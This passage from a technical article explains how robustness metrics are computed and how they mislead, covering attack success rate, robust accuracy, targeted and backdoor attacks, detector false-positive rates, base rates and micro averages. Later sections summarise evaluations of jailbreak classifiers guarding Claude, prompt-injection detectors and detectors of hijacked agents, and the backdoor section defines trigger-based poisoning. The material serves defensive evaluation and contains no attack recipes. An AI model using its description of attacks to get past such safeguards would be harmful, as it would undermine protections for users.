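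In the example, this is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.03 = 0.51.

The last term is zero if the classifier made no errors for the attack to correct. It is also zero if the tester attacks only the inputs that the classifier originally got right and counts the rest as wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do this, which gives them the shorter formula, clean accuracy × (1 − ASR). AutoAttack also skips inputs that the classifier already gets wrong.

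For robust accuracy in the strict sense, the last term is always zero, since leaving the input alone is one of the allowed alterations. In the example, robust accuracy is therefore at most 48%, although accuracy under this attack is 51%. The 51% includes three inputs that the classifier gets wrong when they are left unaltered.

An attack is unlikely to correct a classifier's mistake if it raises the loss for the true label, because that pushes the classifier away from the right answer. A correction is more likely if the attack pushes each input away from the label the classifier currently gives it, because moving away from a wrong label can lead to the right one. An image altered to fool one model can also correct another model's error by chance.

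The names for these accuracies also vary. The *Glossary* of HEART, another Python library for robustness testing, uses "robust accuracy" for accuracy on all samples after an attack, and "adversarial accuracy" for accuracy after an attack on the samples that were classified correctly before it. If "accuracy on" a group means the share of that group classified correctly, the example has a robust accuracy of 51% and an adversarial accuracy of 48/80, or 60%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also use "adversarial accuracy", but divide by all inputs, which gives 48%. HEART's adversarial accuracy equals 1 − ASR, and it can be much higher than robust accuracy for a classifier that makes many mistakes without an attack.

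### When the two measures rank models differently

Because robust accuracy depends on clean accuracy and ASR does not, the two can put models in opposite orders:

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 54% | 40% |
| Model B | 70% | 49% | 30% |

Out of 1,000 inputs, classifier A gets 900 right before the attack. The attack makes it misclassify 360 of those (40%), leaving 540 right. Classifier B gets 700 right before the attack and misclassifies 210 of those (30%) under attack, leaving 490 right. A has the higher robust accuracy (54% compared with 49%), but the attack succeeds less often against B.

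Robust accuracy is clean accuracy × (1 − ASR), so when the rankings disagree in this way, the model with higher robust accuracy despite its higher ASR must also have higher clean accuracy. A is therefore the better choice for actual use, because it gives more correct answers both with and without an attack.

The same holds if an attacker alters only some of the inputs. Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, judge defences by a weighted mean of accuracy with and without an attack, and assume that half the inputs are attacked. A's accuracy would be 72% and B's 59.5% on that assumption.

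Another reason to rank models by robust accuracy is that a model's ASR can improve without the model becoming more robust. Suppose someone changes model A so that it mislabels the 360 breakable inputs even when they are unaltered. The new model is worse, because its clean accuracy falls to 54% while its robust accuracy stays at 54%, but its ASR drops from 40% to zero, the best possible score. A classifier that gives every input the same label also has an ASR of zero.

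Djilani and colleagues prefer ASR to robust accuracy because ASR isolates the effect of the attack, while robust accuracy also depends on how well the model performed beforehand. For example, two classifiers could both have a robust accuracy of 49%, one with a clean accuracy of 50% and the other with 98%. The ASR is 2% for the first, which loses almost none of its correct answers, and 50% for the second, which loses half. A developer would want to make the first more accurate in general and the second harder to attack.

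But ASR compares two models on different inputs. A's rate covers 900 inputs and B's covers 700, and B's 700 may be mostly inputs that are easy to classify and would be hard to attack successfully in any model. One remedy is to calculate both rates on only the inputs that both models classify correctly without an attack, of which there are at least 600 here. If B's rate is still lower on these, B is probably better at resisting the attack.

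Real classifiers show the same kind of reversal. Under attack, the five-layer network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard drops from 44.73% to 32.64% accuracy, an ASR of 27.0%. Mehouachi and Jabari's network drops from 79.81% to 42.43%, an ASR of 46.8%. The five-layer network loses a smaller share of its correct answers, but it also gives fewer correct answers under attack.

Two classifiers with the same accuracy under attack can also have different ASRs. In Dong and colleagues' tests, PGD-AT and ADP both had an accuracy of 56.0% under the one-step attack FGSM, but their clean accuracies were 87.3% and 94.1%. Assuming the attack corrected no errors, it succeeded on about 36% of the images that PGD-AT had classified correctly and about 40% of those that ADP had.

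In Djilani and colleagues' own results, two models swap places depending on the measure, which is harder to explain. By robust accuracy, they call Swin-L the most robust of their nine models, at 59.56% against 58.50% for an ensemble of two networks. By ASR under AutoAttack, they call the ensemble the most robust, at 25.48% against Swin-L's 25.98%. If these ASRs were shares of the images classified correctly before the attack, clean accuracy would have to be about 80.5% for Swin-L and 78.5% for the ensemble. Yet they describe the ensemble as an improvement in clean accuracy. The printed formula could explain this, because it counts all label changes, including those among images that were already misclassified. The two models differ by only about one point in robust accuracy and half a point in ASR, so the choice of formula may well decide which comes first.

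Robust accuracy and ASR rank attacks on a single fixed model in the same order if no attack corrects the model's errors. Clean accuracy is the same for every attack, so the attack with the highest ASR also leaves the lowest robust accuracy. Comparing attacks across papers is harder. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticises papers for using incompatible success criteria, since some report ASR at a fixed budget and others report the median size of the alteration that an attack needs. It also discusses the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, which is smaller for more effective attacks, but warns that this area can't be fairly compared between models because it depends on clean accuracy. Plotting 1 − ASR instead would start every curve at 100%, but the curves of different models would then describe different sets of inputs.

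Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fix the success rate, at 90%, instead of the distortion. They then find the smallest distortion, measured as mean squared error per pixel, at which the attack reaches that rate. This still separates models when an attack allowed a large distortion would succeed against all of them. They trained networks on the same pictures at four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and found that the distortion needed tended to fall as the resolution rose.

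### Targeted attacks

For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count how often the classifier gives the label that the attacker chose:

targeted ASR = (1/N) × (number of inputs i with C(A(xᵢ)) = tᵢ),

where tᵢ is the chosen label for input i and N is the number of all inputs. Their untargeted ASR leaves out inputs that were wrong before, but this formula keeps them in.

Because of this difference, a targeted rate can exceed an untargeted one even though every targeted success is also an error. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 inputs correctly before a targeted attack. After the attack, it mislabels 32 of those 80, and 30 of the 32 get the label the attacker chose. So do 15 of the other 20 inputs, perhaps because the classifier was less sure of them. The targeted ASR is (30 + 15)/100, or 45%. For the same altered inputs, counting any wrong label as a success, but only among the 80 inputs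 classified correctly before the attack, gives 32/80, or 40%.

When targeted and untargeted success rates are calculated for the same altered inputs with the same denominator, the targeted rate can't be higher. For example, Zhao and Stamm put black and white stickers on six kinds of US road sign, trying to make a classifier label each one as each of 15 other signs, which gave 90 photographs. The classifier misclassified all 90, an untargeted success rate of 100%. It classified 86 of them as the sign the attacker wanted, a targeted rate of 95.56%. The other four attacks didn't produce the intended label, though they would still be dangerous on a road.

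Zhao and Stamm count all errors after the attack, including any that the classifier would have made without it. This probably did not inflate the untargeted rate, because the classifier correctly identified the signs in all 66 photographs taken without stickers. If its accuracy on these signs had been the 91% reported by the researchers who trained it, about nine points of the untargeted rate could have come from signs it would have misread anyway.

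Targeted rates also depend on how the tester picks the target labels. For each image, Dong and colleagues pick one at random from all the classes except the true one. The attack would usually be easier if the target were the wrong label with the highest score, and harder if it were the one with the lowest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish between the average over all pairs of original and target classes and the result for the hardest pair. These can differ because an attack may get most cat images classified as dogs but few as lorries.

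The number of classes also affects how often an untargeted attack produces the target label by chance. If its errors fall evenly on all the wrong labels, one in nine will match a randomly chosen target on CIFAR-10, and one in 999 on ImageNet. With two classes, all of them will. A targeted success rate of 10% could therefore be close to what an untargeted attack achieves by chance on CIFAR-10, while on ImageNet it would show that the attack has control over the label.

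Targeted attacks are not always much harder than untargeted ones. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that forcing a particular label took only modestly more distortion than causing any error, and that the gap narrowed as image resolution increased. But at a small fixed budget, even a modest difference in the distortion needed can produce a large difference between targeted and untargeted success rates.

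### Inputs that already belong to the target class

Testers often use one target label for the whole test set. An accurate classifier gives that label to any inputs that already belong to the target class, even without an attack, and a formula can wrongly count these inputs as successes. SecML-Torch's code does this unless the tester removes them first, because it returns the share of predictions that match the target label.

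This puts a floor under the targeted rate. An attack that does nothing scores the share of inputs that the classifier already labels as the target class. Let q be the share of inputs that belong to the target class, and suppose the classifier labels them all correctly before and after the attack. If the attack succeeds on a share s of the other inputs, then

reported rate = q + (1 − q) × s.

For an attack that succeeds on 30% of the inputs outside the target class, the reported rate would be as follows:

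| Test set | Share in target class | Reported rate | Rate outside the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal classes | 50% | 65% | 30% |
| Ten equal classes | 10% | 37% | 30% |
| A thousand equal classes | 0.1% | 30.07% | 30% |

A reader who knows q can correct for the inflation by calculating (reported rate − q) / (1 − q). Dong and colleagues avoid most of the problem by never choosing the true class as the target, but an input that the classifier had already mistaken for its target class would still count as a success.

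Backdoor tests are especially prone to this error. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the classifier learns to give a chosen label to any input that carries a trigger, such as a small coloured square in one corner. To measure the success rate, the tester adds the trigger to test images and counts how many get the chosen label. On a test set with ten equal classes, an accurate classifier with no backdoor would score about 10%, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class. A defence that lowered the rate from 100% to 10% might therefore have removed the backdoor, but a reader could conclude that the trigger still worked on one image in ten. Leaving out the images of the target class would lower the rate to about zero.

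The floor is highest when the target class is the largest. The malware filter from the first example passed 887 of 1,000 files as benign before any attack. If "benign" is the target label and the tester counts all the files, an attacker who does nothing has a success rate of 88.7%. The rate drops to 5% if the tester counts only the 100 malicious files, because the filter already missed five of them, and to zero if the tester counts only the 95 that the filter detected.

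## True and false positive rates when the attacker alters only one class

In detection tasks, attackers usually alter only the positives, since someone spreading a virus has a reason to disguise it but people sending ordinary files don't. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) describes the attacker of a security detector as wanting "malicious" classified as "benign". *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, 2023) makes the same assumption for spam and malware, and proves robustness only for the "sensitive" class that attackers try to disguise.

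Such an attack moves inputs from the TP cell of the confusion matrix to the FN cell and leaves FP and TN alone. Suppose attackers rewrite all 100 malicious files in the malware example, and 57 of the 95 that the filter used to detect now evade it:

| | Before the attack | After the attack | If every malicious file evades |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP / FN | 95 / 5 | 38 / 62 | 0 / 100 |
| FP / TN | 18 / 882 | 18 / 882 | 18 / 882 |
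| TPR | 95% | 38% | 0% |
| FPR | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| ASR | – | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 97.7% | 92.0% | 88.2% |
| Precision | 84.1% | 67.9% | 0% |

The new TPR is the old one × (1 − ASR), or 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, provided that the attack doesn't make the filter detect any of the five malware files it missed before. Accuracy falls by only p × TPR × ASR, where p is the share of files that are malware. Here the drop is 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.6, or 5.7 percentage points. Accuracy can't fall below (1 − p) × (1 − FPR), which is 88.2% here, because the attacker doesn't alter the benign files. Precision falls even though the attack causes no false alarms, because there are fewer true positives and still 18 false positives.

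Under attack, this filter misses 62% of the malware but still has an accuracy of 92.0%. That accuracy would be extraordinary for an image classifier on RobustBench, where the attacker alters every input.

### Leaving the benign class out of accuracy

In *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023) tested detectors of malicious network traffic by altering only the malicious flows (records of individual network connections), with up to 30 attempts on each. Even if every altered flow evaded detection, accuracy could still be as high as the share of benign flows. That share was 45.7% in one dataset, IoT-23, and 0.07% in the other, Bot-IoT. They therefore calculated accuracy on the malicious flows alone. With two classes, this is the TPR, because TN and FP are both zero without benign flows.

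On IoT-23, all four models had an accuracy above 99% before the attack. XGBoost did worst under attack, falling to 68.35%. If the test had included the benign flows and XGBoost had classified nearly all of them correctly, its accuracy would have been about 82.8%. Bot-IoT has so few benign flows that including them would have raised the lowest score there, LightGBM's 26.04%, by less than a tenth of a point. The second-lowest score on Bot-IoT, 34.31%, came from an anomaly detector that was below 85% even before the attack, so the attack caused only part of its shortfall.

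Accuracy measured without the benign class doesn't count false alarms. After training with altered copies of the malicious flows, the anomaly detector kept an accuracy of 99.98% on IoT-23 throughout the attack, but a detector that flags all traffic would have scored 100%. Vitorino and colleagues chose their models' settings with a measure that penalises false alarms, so their detector probably wasn't flagging everything, but we can't rule that out from the accuracy alone.

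With several malicious classes, an error isn't always an evasion. If a detector mistakes a denial-of-service flow for command-and-control traffic, it still raises an alarm. In a version of the IoT-23 test with separate classes for different attacks, LightGBM's accuracy on malicious flows was 32.11% when the attacker wanted any wrong label and 57.78% when the attacker wanted "benign". The first figure understates the detection rate, because many of the roughly 68% of flows that were misclassified had received another malicious label.

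Testers can also count evasions that aren't real. Vitorino and colleagues give the example of an attack that overloads a server by sending packets in quick succession. An attacker can lengthen the gaps between packets until a detector passes the flow as benign, but the flow may then be too slow to overload anything. If so, the detector is right, and the tester should count a true negative instead of a false negative. Their attack method therefore limits each change to values seen in real attacks of the same kind.

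### Attacks that cause false alarms

The opposite attack moves inputs from TN to FP. If an attacker alters benign files so that the malware filter flags another 90 of them, FP rises from 18 to 108 and the FPR from 2% to 12%, while the TPR stays at 95%. Precision falls to 95/203, or 46.8%, and accuracy to 88.7%. Accuracy is almost the same when every malicious file evades the filter, even though the filter then catches none of the malware instead of 95%.

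*RedHerring Attack* (2025) demonstrates an attack of this sort on text classifiers paired with a detector, a second program that checks whether someone has tampered with the text. The attack alters texts so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still gives the right label. Under this attack, the three detectors had FPRs of 40% to 80%, 12% to 69% and 19% to 52%, depending on the test. In one test on 1,000 news articles, a detector flagged 685, of which the classifier had labelled 673 correctly. Some of these alarms would have occurred anyway, since the detectors also made mistakes before the attack.

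### Three meanings of "positive"

*RedHerring Attack* counts these alarms as false positives even though an attacker had altered the texts. Whether that is right depends on what "positive" means, and papers use the word in at least three ways.

For the malware filter, a positive is a file in the malicious class, whereas for a detector of adversarial examples it is usually an input that someone has altered. An unaltered virus is therefore positive for the filter and negative for the detector. The two meanings are roughly the same for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system will read. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting such instructions in web pages, treats attacked pages as positive, so a page belongs to the positive class because it was attacked.

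Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, use "positive" for an input that the system rejects, or declines to label. Rejecting an unaltered image may be a good decision if the network would have mislabelled it, but it would count as a false positive if the system were judged as a detector of alterations. Addepalli and colleagues instead limit only the rejection of unaltered images that the network would have labelled correctly. These rejected images can make up at most 10% of all unaltered images.

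The texts in *RedHerring Attack* are true positives if "positive" means any altered text, and false positives if it means only text altered in a way that fools the classifier.

### A classifier guarded by a detector

When a detector screens a classifier's inputs, an attack succeeds in real use only if it changes the prediction and evades detection. For this reason, *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) criticised earlier work for measuring the two separately. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) adds that TPR alone is not enough to judge a detector, since attacks that fail to fool the classifier don't need to be detected.

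Take 100 images that a classifier labels correctly before an attack. The attack makes it mislabel 70 of them and has no effect on the other 30. Two detectors, A and B, examine all 100 altered images:

| | Flagged, classifier wrong | Flagged, classifier right | Passed, classifier wrong | Passed, classifier right | Detector's TPR | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
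| Detector B | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 0% |

Detector A has the higher TPR, but 20 attacks get through it and none get through B. Thirty of A's alarms are on images that the classifier would have labelled correctly anyway. In general, if the attack fools the classifier on a share s of the inputs and the detector flags a share t of the same inputs, the share of attacks that succeed against the whole system is at least s − t (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of s and 1 − t. For detector A, this only narrows the rate to between 0% and 20%. To find the exact rate, the tester has to record both outcomes for each input.

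*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the ASR against the classifier alone by the conditional evasion rate, which is the share of the resulting errors that the detector misses. The product is the joint success rate, which for detector A is 70% × 20/70 = 20%. The paper calls 1 minus this rate "robust accuracy", but it is not quite the robust accuracy defined earlier. It leaves out inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack, and it counts rejecting an altered image as a success even when the classifier was right about it.

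### Why the false positive rate belongs beside the attack success rate

A system that rejects every input has an ASR of zero but is useless, which only its FPR of 100% would show. Yun and colleagues report results that show this trade-off between ASR and FPR for their own detector, against an attacker who knows how both the classifier and the detector work. The joint success rate was 66.3% when they set the threshold to reject 5% of unaltered images, and fell to 19.2% when they set it to reject half of them. Quoting the 19.2% without its FPR would make the defence look more than three times as good as it does at the 5% setting.

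*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) includes the FPR in the name of its measure, SR@5, which is the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the detector's threshold gives an FPR of 5%. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that the classifier gave 94% of the inputs the attacker's label and the detector caught none of those, or that the classifier gave all of the inputs that label and the detector caught 6%.

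An FPR measured on unaltered inputs can still miss a serious weakness, because an attacker may be able to provoke rejections. Addepalli and colleagues ran six attacks on several CIFAR-10 networks, all with the same limit on rejecting unaltered images:

| Network | Accepted and right under all attacks | Accepted and wrong under at least one | Rejected under at least one | Reported robust accuracy |
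|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 43.99% | 42.00% | 44.19% | 51.15% |
| FLSS (their own method) | 43.16% | 33.69% | 47.42% | 56.16% |
| CCAT | 0.00% | 8.52% | 100.00% | 0.00% |

CCAT is a network trained to have low confidence in altered images. It is easily the best of the three when judged by how often an attacker can get a wrong answer accepted. But for every image in the test set, at least one attack made it refuse to answer, which would help an attacker who wants to disable the system. (CCAT's developers intended a stricter limit of 1% on rejecting unaltered images.) Addepalli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can't safely abstain at high speed, because the driver may not take over in time.

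The last column of the table divides the first column by the sum of the first two, so it leaves out images that the network never gets wrong but sometimes rejects. FLSS scores five points higher than PGD-AT on this measure, even though it gives slightly fewer images an accepted, correct answer under all attacks.

The rarer attacks are, the more a defence's mistakes on unattacked inputs matter. Zhao and Stamm tested a defence for road signs that restored the right label on 70% of attacked signs but caused errors on 16.7% of unattacked ones. A variant restored the right label on only 35.6% of attacked signs but caused no errors on unattacked ones. They assumed that half of all signs are attacked, which gives the first defence an overall accuracy of 76.7% and the variant 67.8%. The variant is more accurate if fewer than about a third of signs are attacked. If one sign in 10,000 were attacked,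 the first defence's accuracy would be about 83.3% and the variant's about 99.99%.

### One attack in 10,000 inputs

The malware filter's precision, already down to 4.5% when one file in 1,000 is malicious, drops below 0.5% at one in 10,000. In a million files, that share makes 100 malicious files and 999,900 benign ones:

| Filter | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 95%, FPR 2% | 95 | 19,998 | 0.47% |
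| The same filter under attack: TPR 38%, FPR 2% | 38 | 19,998 | 0.19% |
| TPR 100%, FPR 2% | 100 | 19,998 | 0.50% |
| TPR 95%, FPR 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| TPR 95%, FPR 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |

Even before the attack, an analyst would open about 211 false alarms for each real one. Perfect detection would barely improve this ratio, while cutting the FPR to 0.01% would make about half the alarms real. Axelsson (1999) used the same reasoning in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* to conclude that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance.

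The same arithmetic applies to newer work on AI systems. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless interactions would have a precision of 0.9% if one interaction in 10,000 were an attack. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares prompt-injection detectors by their TPR at an FPR of 1%, because real systems process far more harmless text than injected text. This is a sensible way to rank detectors, but at one attack in 10,000, even a detector that caught every attack at that FPR would have 99% false alarms.

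Published precision figures can be much higher than the precision in real use, because attacks usually make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. *CT0* (2026) tests a classifier of harmful requests on 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, all worded adversarially. One version detects 94.4% of the harmful requests, with an FPR of 14.8% and a precision of 98.4%. The precision is high mainly because nine in ten of the requests are harmful. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of 0.06%.

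That second figure is probably too pessimistic, because ordinary requests should be easier to recognise as harmless than the 210 in the test. The difficulty of the harmless examples makes a large difference. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. If 2% of runs are attacks, its precision is 11.7% when all the other runs are ordinary and 3.9% when they are all hard negatives.

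Moving the threshold doesn't always solve this. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) trained three prompt-injection detectors that did very well on inputs like their training data but flagged many harmless texts about security topics. About a third of the wrongly flagged texts got an injection probability above 0.9, so a threshold high enough to let them through would also miss many real attacks. *PIDS-Bench* criticises benchmarks that measure only end-to-end attack success because they don't penalise such false alarms.

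### An evaluation that measures both sides

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports both resistance to attack and refusals on real traffic. The classifiers guard Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers despite its safeguards. The harmful answers in this case are about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Paid testers looked for a single strategy that would work on eight forbidden questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a strategy that got answers to more than five of them, each scoring at least half as high for harmful detail as an unguarded model's answer.

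| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but it refuses somewhat more traffic than the two systems above it. Its refusal rate of 0.050% comes from a month of real use of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the classifiers running in the background. That rate includes any real attacks they caught, so the FPR should be slightly lower. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, at most a fifth of the refusals could be correct. That share would be at most 2.6% at the 0.38% refusal rate that an earlier paper reported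 for the original version of these classifiers.

The evidence on attacks is limited despite the large number of attempts. If the final system were no better than the two classifiers in sequence, testers would have had about a 50% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it were no better than the previous generation, the chance would still be about 12%. The rate per thousand attempts is also not an ASR in the usual sense, because testers may make thousands of attempts while developing one strategy.

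Cunningham and colleagues also give an ordinary ASR for one component, a classifier that needs little compute and uses the guarded model's internal signals. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was harmful and the classifier never flagged it. The ASR was about 1.4%, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The component flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, although all had the same refusal rate on WildChat.

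## Extending the counts to k classes by summing them

TPR and FPR require a positive class, and a classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object has no obvious one. The usual solution is to treat each class in turn as positive and all the others as negative. This gives a TP, FP, FN and TN for each class, known as one-versus-rest counts. Summing each count over the classes gives four totals for the whole classifier. A rate calculated from these totals is a micro average, whereas a macro average is the mean of the rates calculated for each class.

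With one label per input, the micro-averaged TPR, precision and F1 (a combination of precision and TPR) all equal accuracy. The micro-averaged FPR and the "accuracy" calculated from the four totals are more misleading, because they improve as the number of classes grows, even if an attacker has made the classifier wrong about every input.

### One class against the rest

Suppose an attacker alters 100 inputs to a classifier with three classes. After the attack, the confusion matrix is:

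| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True A | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| True B | 10 | 15 | 5 | 30 |
| True C | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 40 | 15 | 100 |

The classifier is right about the 50 inputs on the diagonal, so its accuracy under attack is 50%.

To get the counts for class B, start with the 15 on the diagonal, which is TP. The rest of B's row is FN (10 + 5 = 15), and the rest of B's column is FP (15 + 10 = 25). The four cells outside B's row and column add up to TN (30 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 45). The same steps for the other classes give:

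| Positive class | TP | FN | FP | TN | TPR | FPR | (TP + TN) / all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 60% | 30% | 65% |
| B | 15 | 15 | 25 | 45 | 50% | 35.7% | 60% |
| C | 5 | 15 | 10 | 70 | 25% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Sum | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50% | 25% | 66.7% |

The 45 true negatives for B include ten mistakes: five As that the classifier labelled C and five Cs that it labelled A. They count as true negatives because they are not Bs and the classifier didn't call them Bs. Krause (2016), in *Towards the Improvement of Automated Scientific Document Categorization by Deep Learning*, points out that such items are true negatives "regardless of whether they were correctly classified". This can't happen with two classes, because an input that is negative and predicted negative has the right label.

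Class C shows the effect. The classifier recognises only a quarter of the Cs, its worst result for any class, but C has the highest figure in the last column. Most of the inputs are not Cs and the classifier seldom predicts C, so C gets 70 true negatives.

In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) ask authors to state which class a rate refers to and, for rates that cover all classes, whether the average is micro or macro.

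### What each input adds to the totals

Summing the counts over all k classes counts each input k times, once for each class. If the classifier gets an input right, the input is a true positive for its own class and a true negative for the other k − 1. If the classifier gets it wrong, the input is a false negative for its true class, a false positive for the predicted class, and a true negative for the remaining k − 2.

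| | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classified correctly | 1 | 0 | 0 | k − 1 |
| Input misclassified | 0 | 1 | 1 | k − 2 |

Let N be the number of inputs and c the number classified correctly, so that accuracy is a = c/N. Then

- summed TP = c
- summed FP = summed FN = N − c
- summed TN = c(k − 1) + (N − c)(k − 2) = (k − 2)N + c.

Together they add up to kN. The rates follow by substitution:

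- micro TPR = c / (c + N − c) = a
- micro precision = c / (c + N − c) = a
- micro F1 = 2c / (2c + 2(N − c)) = a
- micro FPR = (N − c) / ((k − 1)N) = (1 − a) / (k − 1)
- (summed TP + summed TN) / kN = 1 − 2(1 − a)/k.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). We call the last rate "summed accuracy". It equals ordinary accuracy only if k is 2 or the classifier makes no mistakes. In the example, ordinary accuracy is 50% and summed accuracy is 1 − 2 × 0.5/3, or 66.7%.

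Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, call the first three results the micro-collapse theorem. The theorem requires every input to have exactly one true label and one predicted label. Grandini, Bagli and Visani (2020), in *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification*, reach the same result from the confusion matrix. Micro precision divides the sum of the diagonal by the sum of the column totals, while micro TPR divides it by the sum of the row totals, and both of these totals equal the number of inputs.

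A paper that reports accuracy, micro precision, micro recall and micro F1 for such a task therefore reports the same number four times. If the numbers differ, the classifier may have declined to label some inputs, or the tester may have left a class out of the sums. For example, suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 inputs correctly, mislabels 25 and rejects 15. The rejected inputs are false negatives for their true classes but not false positives for any class. Micro recall (micro TPR) is then 60/100, or 60%, and micro precision is 60/85, or 70.6%.

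The totals contain no information beyond N, k and c. In the example, a classifier that labelled all 100 inputs as A would also get 50 right, so it would have the same totals: TP 50, FP 50, FN 50 and TN 150. But its FPR for class A would be 100% instead of 30%, and it would get every B and C wrong. So the totals can't be used to distinguish the original attack from one that succeeded in getting every input labelled A.

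The sums also remove the distinction between misses and false alarms. In the malware example, attackers who disguised their files raised FN without changing FP. When each input has one label and the sum includes all classes, every error is a miss for the true class and a false alarm for the predicted class, so summed FP and summed FN are always equal.

### When every prediction is wrong

Summed accuracy can't fall below 1 − 2/k, and the micro FPR can't rise above 1/(k − 1). Both reach these limits when the classifier gets every example wrong.

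| Number of classes | Summed accuracy, every input wrong | Micro FPR, every input wrong | Summed accuracy, half of inputs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 50% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 80% | 11.1% | 90% |
| 100 | 98% | 1.0% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A classifier with a thousand classes has a micro FPR of about 0.1% even if it misclassifies every input, because each input counts as a negative 999 times and a misclassified input adds only one false positive. An FPR of 0.1% would be very good for a malware filter.

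A low micro FPR can also hide a very high FPR for one class. Suppose an attacker gets a classifier with a thousand equally sized classes to label every image "goldfish". The FPR for "goldfish" is 100%, the FPR for every other class is zero, and the micro FPR is again 0.1%.

The undefended CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench drops from 94.78% accuracy to 0.0% under attack, but its summed accuracy would drop only from 99.0% to 80%. The top entry on the leaderboard, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, would have a summed accuracy of 94.7% under attack. Calculating the undefended network's attack success rate from the relative fall in summed accuracy would give about 19%, although the attack succeeded on every image the network had classified correctly. Even with ordinary accuracy, an exact attack success rate usually requires results for each input with and without the attack.

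The formula multiplies every difference in accuracy by 2/k. With ten classes, it shrinks the gap between those two networks from 73.7 percentage points to 14.7. With a thousand classes, it divides gaps by 500, so a summed accuracy rounded to 99.9% could represent any ordinary accuracy from about 25% to 75%.

A program that gives no label to any input has no true or false positives and k − 1 true negatives per input, so its summed accuracy is 1 − 1/k. A classifier that must choose a label scores higher than this only if it is right more than half the time. The top CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 42.66%, which corresponds to a summed accuracy of 98.85%, lower than the 99% a program would score by giving no label to any image.

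When TPR and FPR are computed from the summed counts, averaging TPR with 1 − FPR doesn't solve the problem, although it is a common way to stop a large negative class from dominating accuracy. A classifier with zero robust accuracy still scores 44.4% on this average with ten classes and just under 50% with a thousand. Random guessing scores 50% with two classes, so a reader could mistake a classifier that is always wrong for one that guesses.

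Readers who suspect that a published figure is a summed accuracy can convert it back. If s is the published figure, then

accuracy = 1 − k(1 − s)/2.

For instance, a summed accuracy of 94% on ten classes corresponds to an ordinary accuracy of 70%. If the conversion gives a negative number, the published figure can't be a summed accuracy over k classes.

### Two classes, and two groups of classes

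With two classes, summed accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy, but the other micro averages can be misleading. The earlier malware filter had 95 true positives, 5 false negatives, 18 false positives and 882 true negatives. If benign files are treated as positive instead, the counts, in the same order, are 882, 18, 5 and 95. Adding the two sets gives 977 true positives, 23 false negatives, 23 false positives and 977 true negatives. The micro TPR is therefore 97.7%, the same as the filter's accuracy, but the filter's TPR for malware is only 95%.

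The difference is much larger under attack:

| | Before the attack | 57 detected files evade | Every malicious file evades |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR for malware | 95% | 38% | 0% |
| Micro TPR over both classes | 97.7% | 92.0% | 88.2% |
| FPR for malware | 2% | 2% | 2% |
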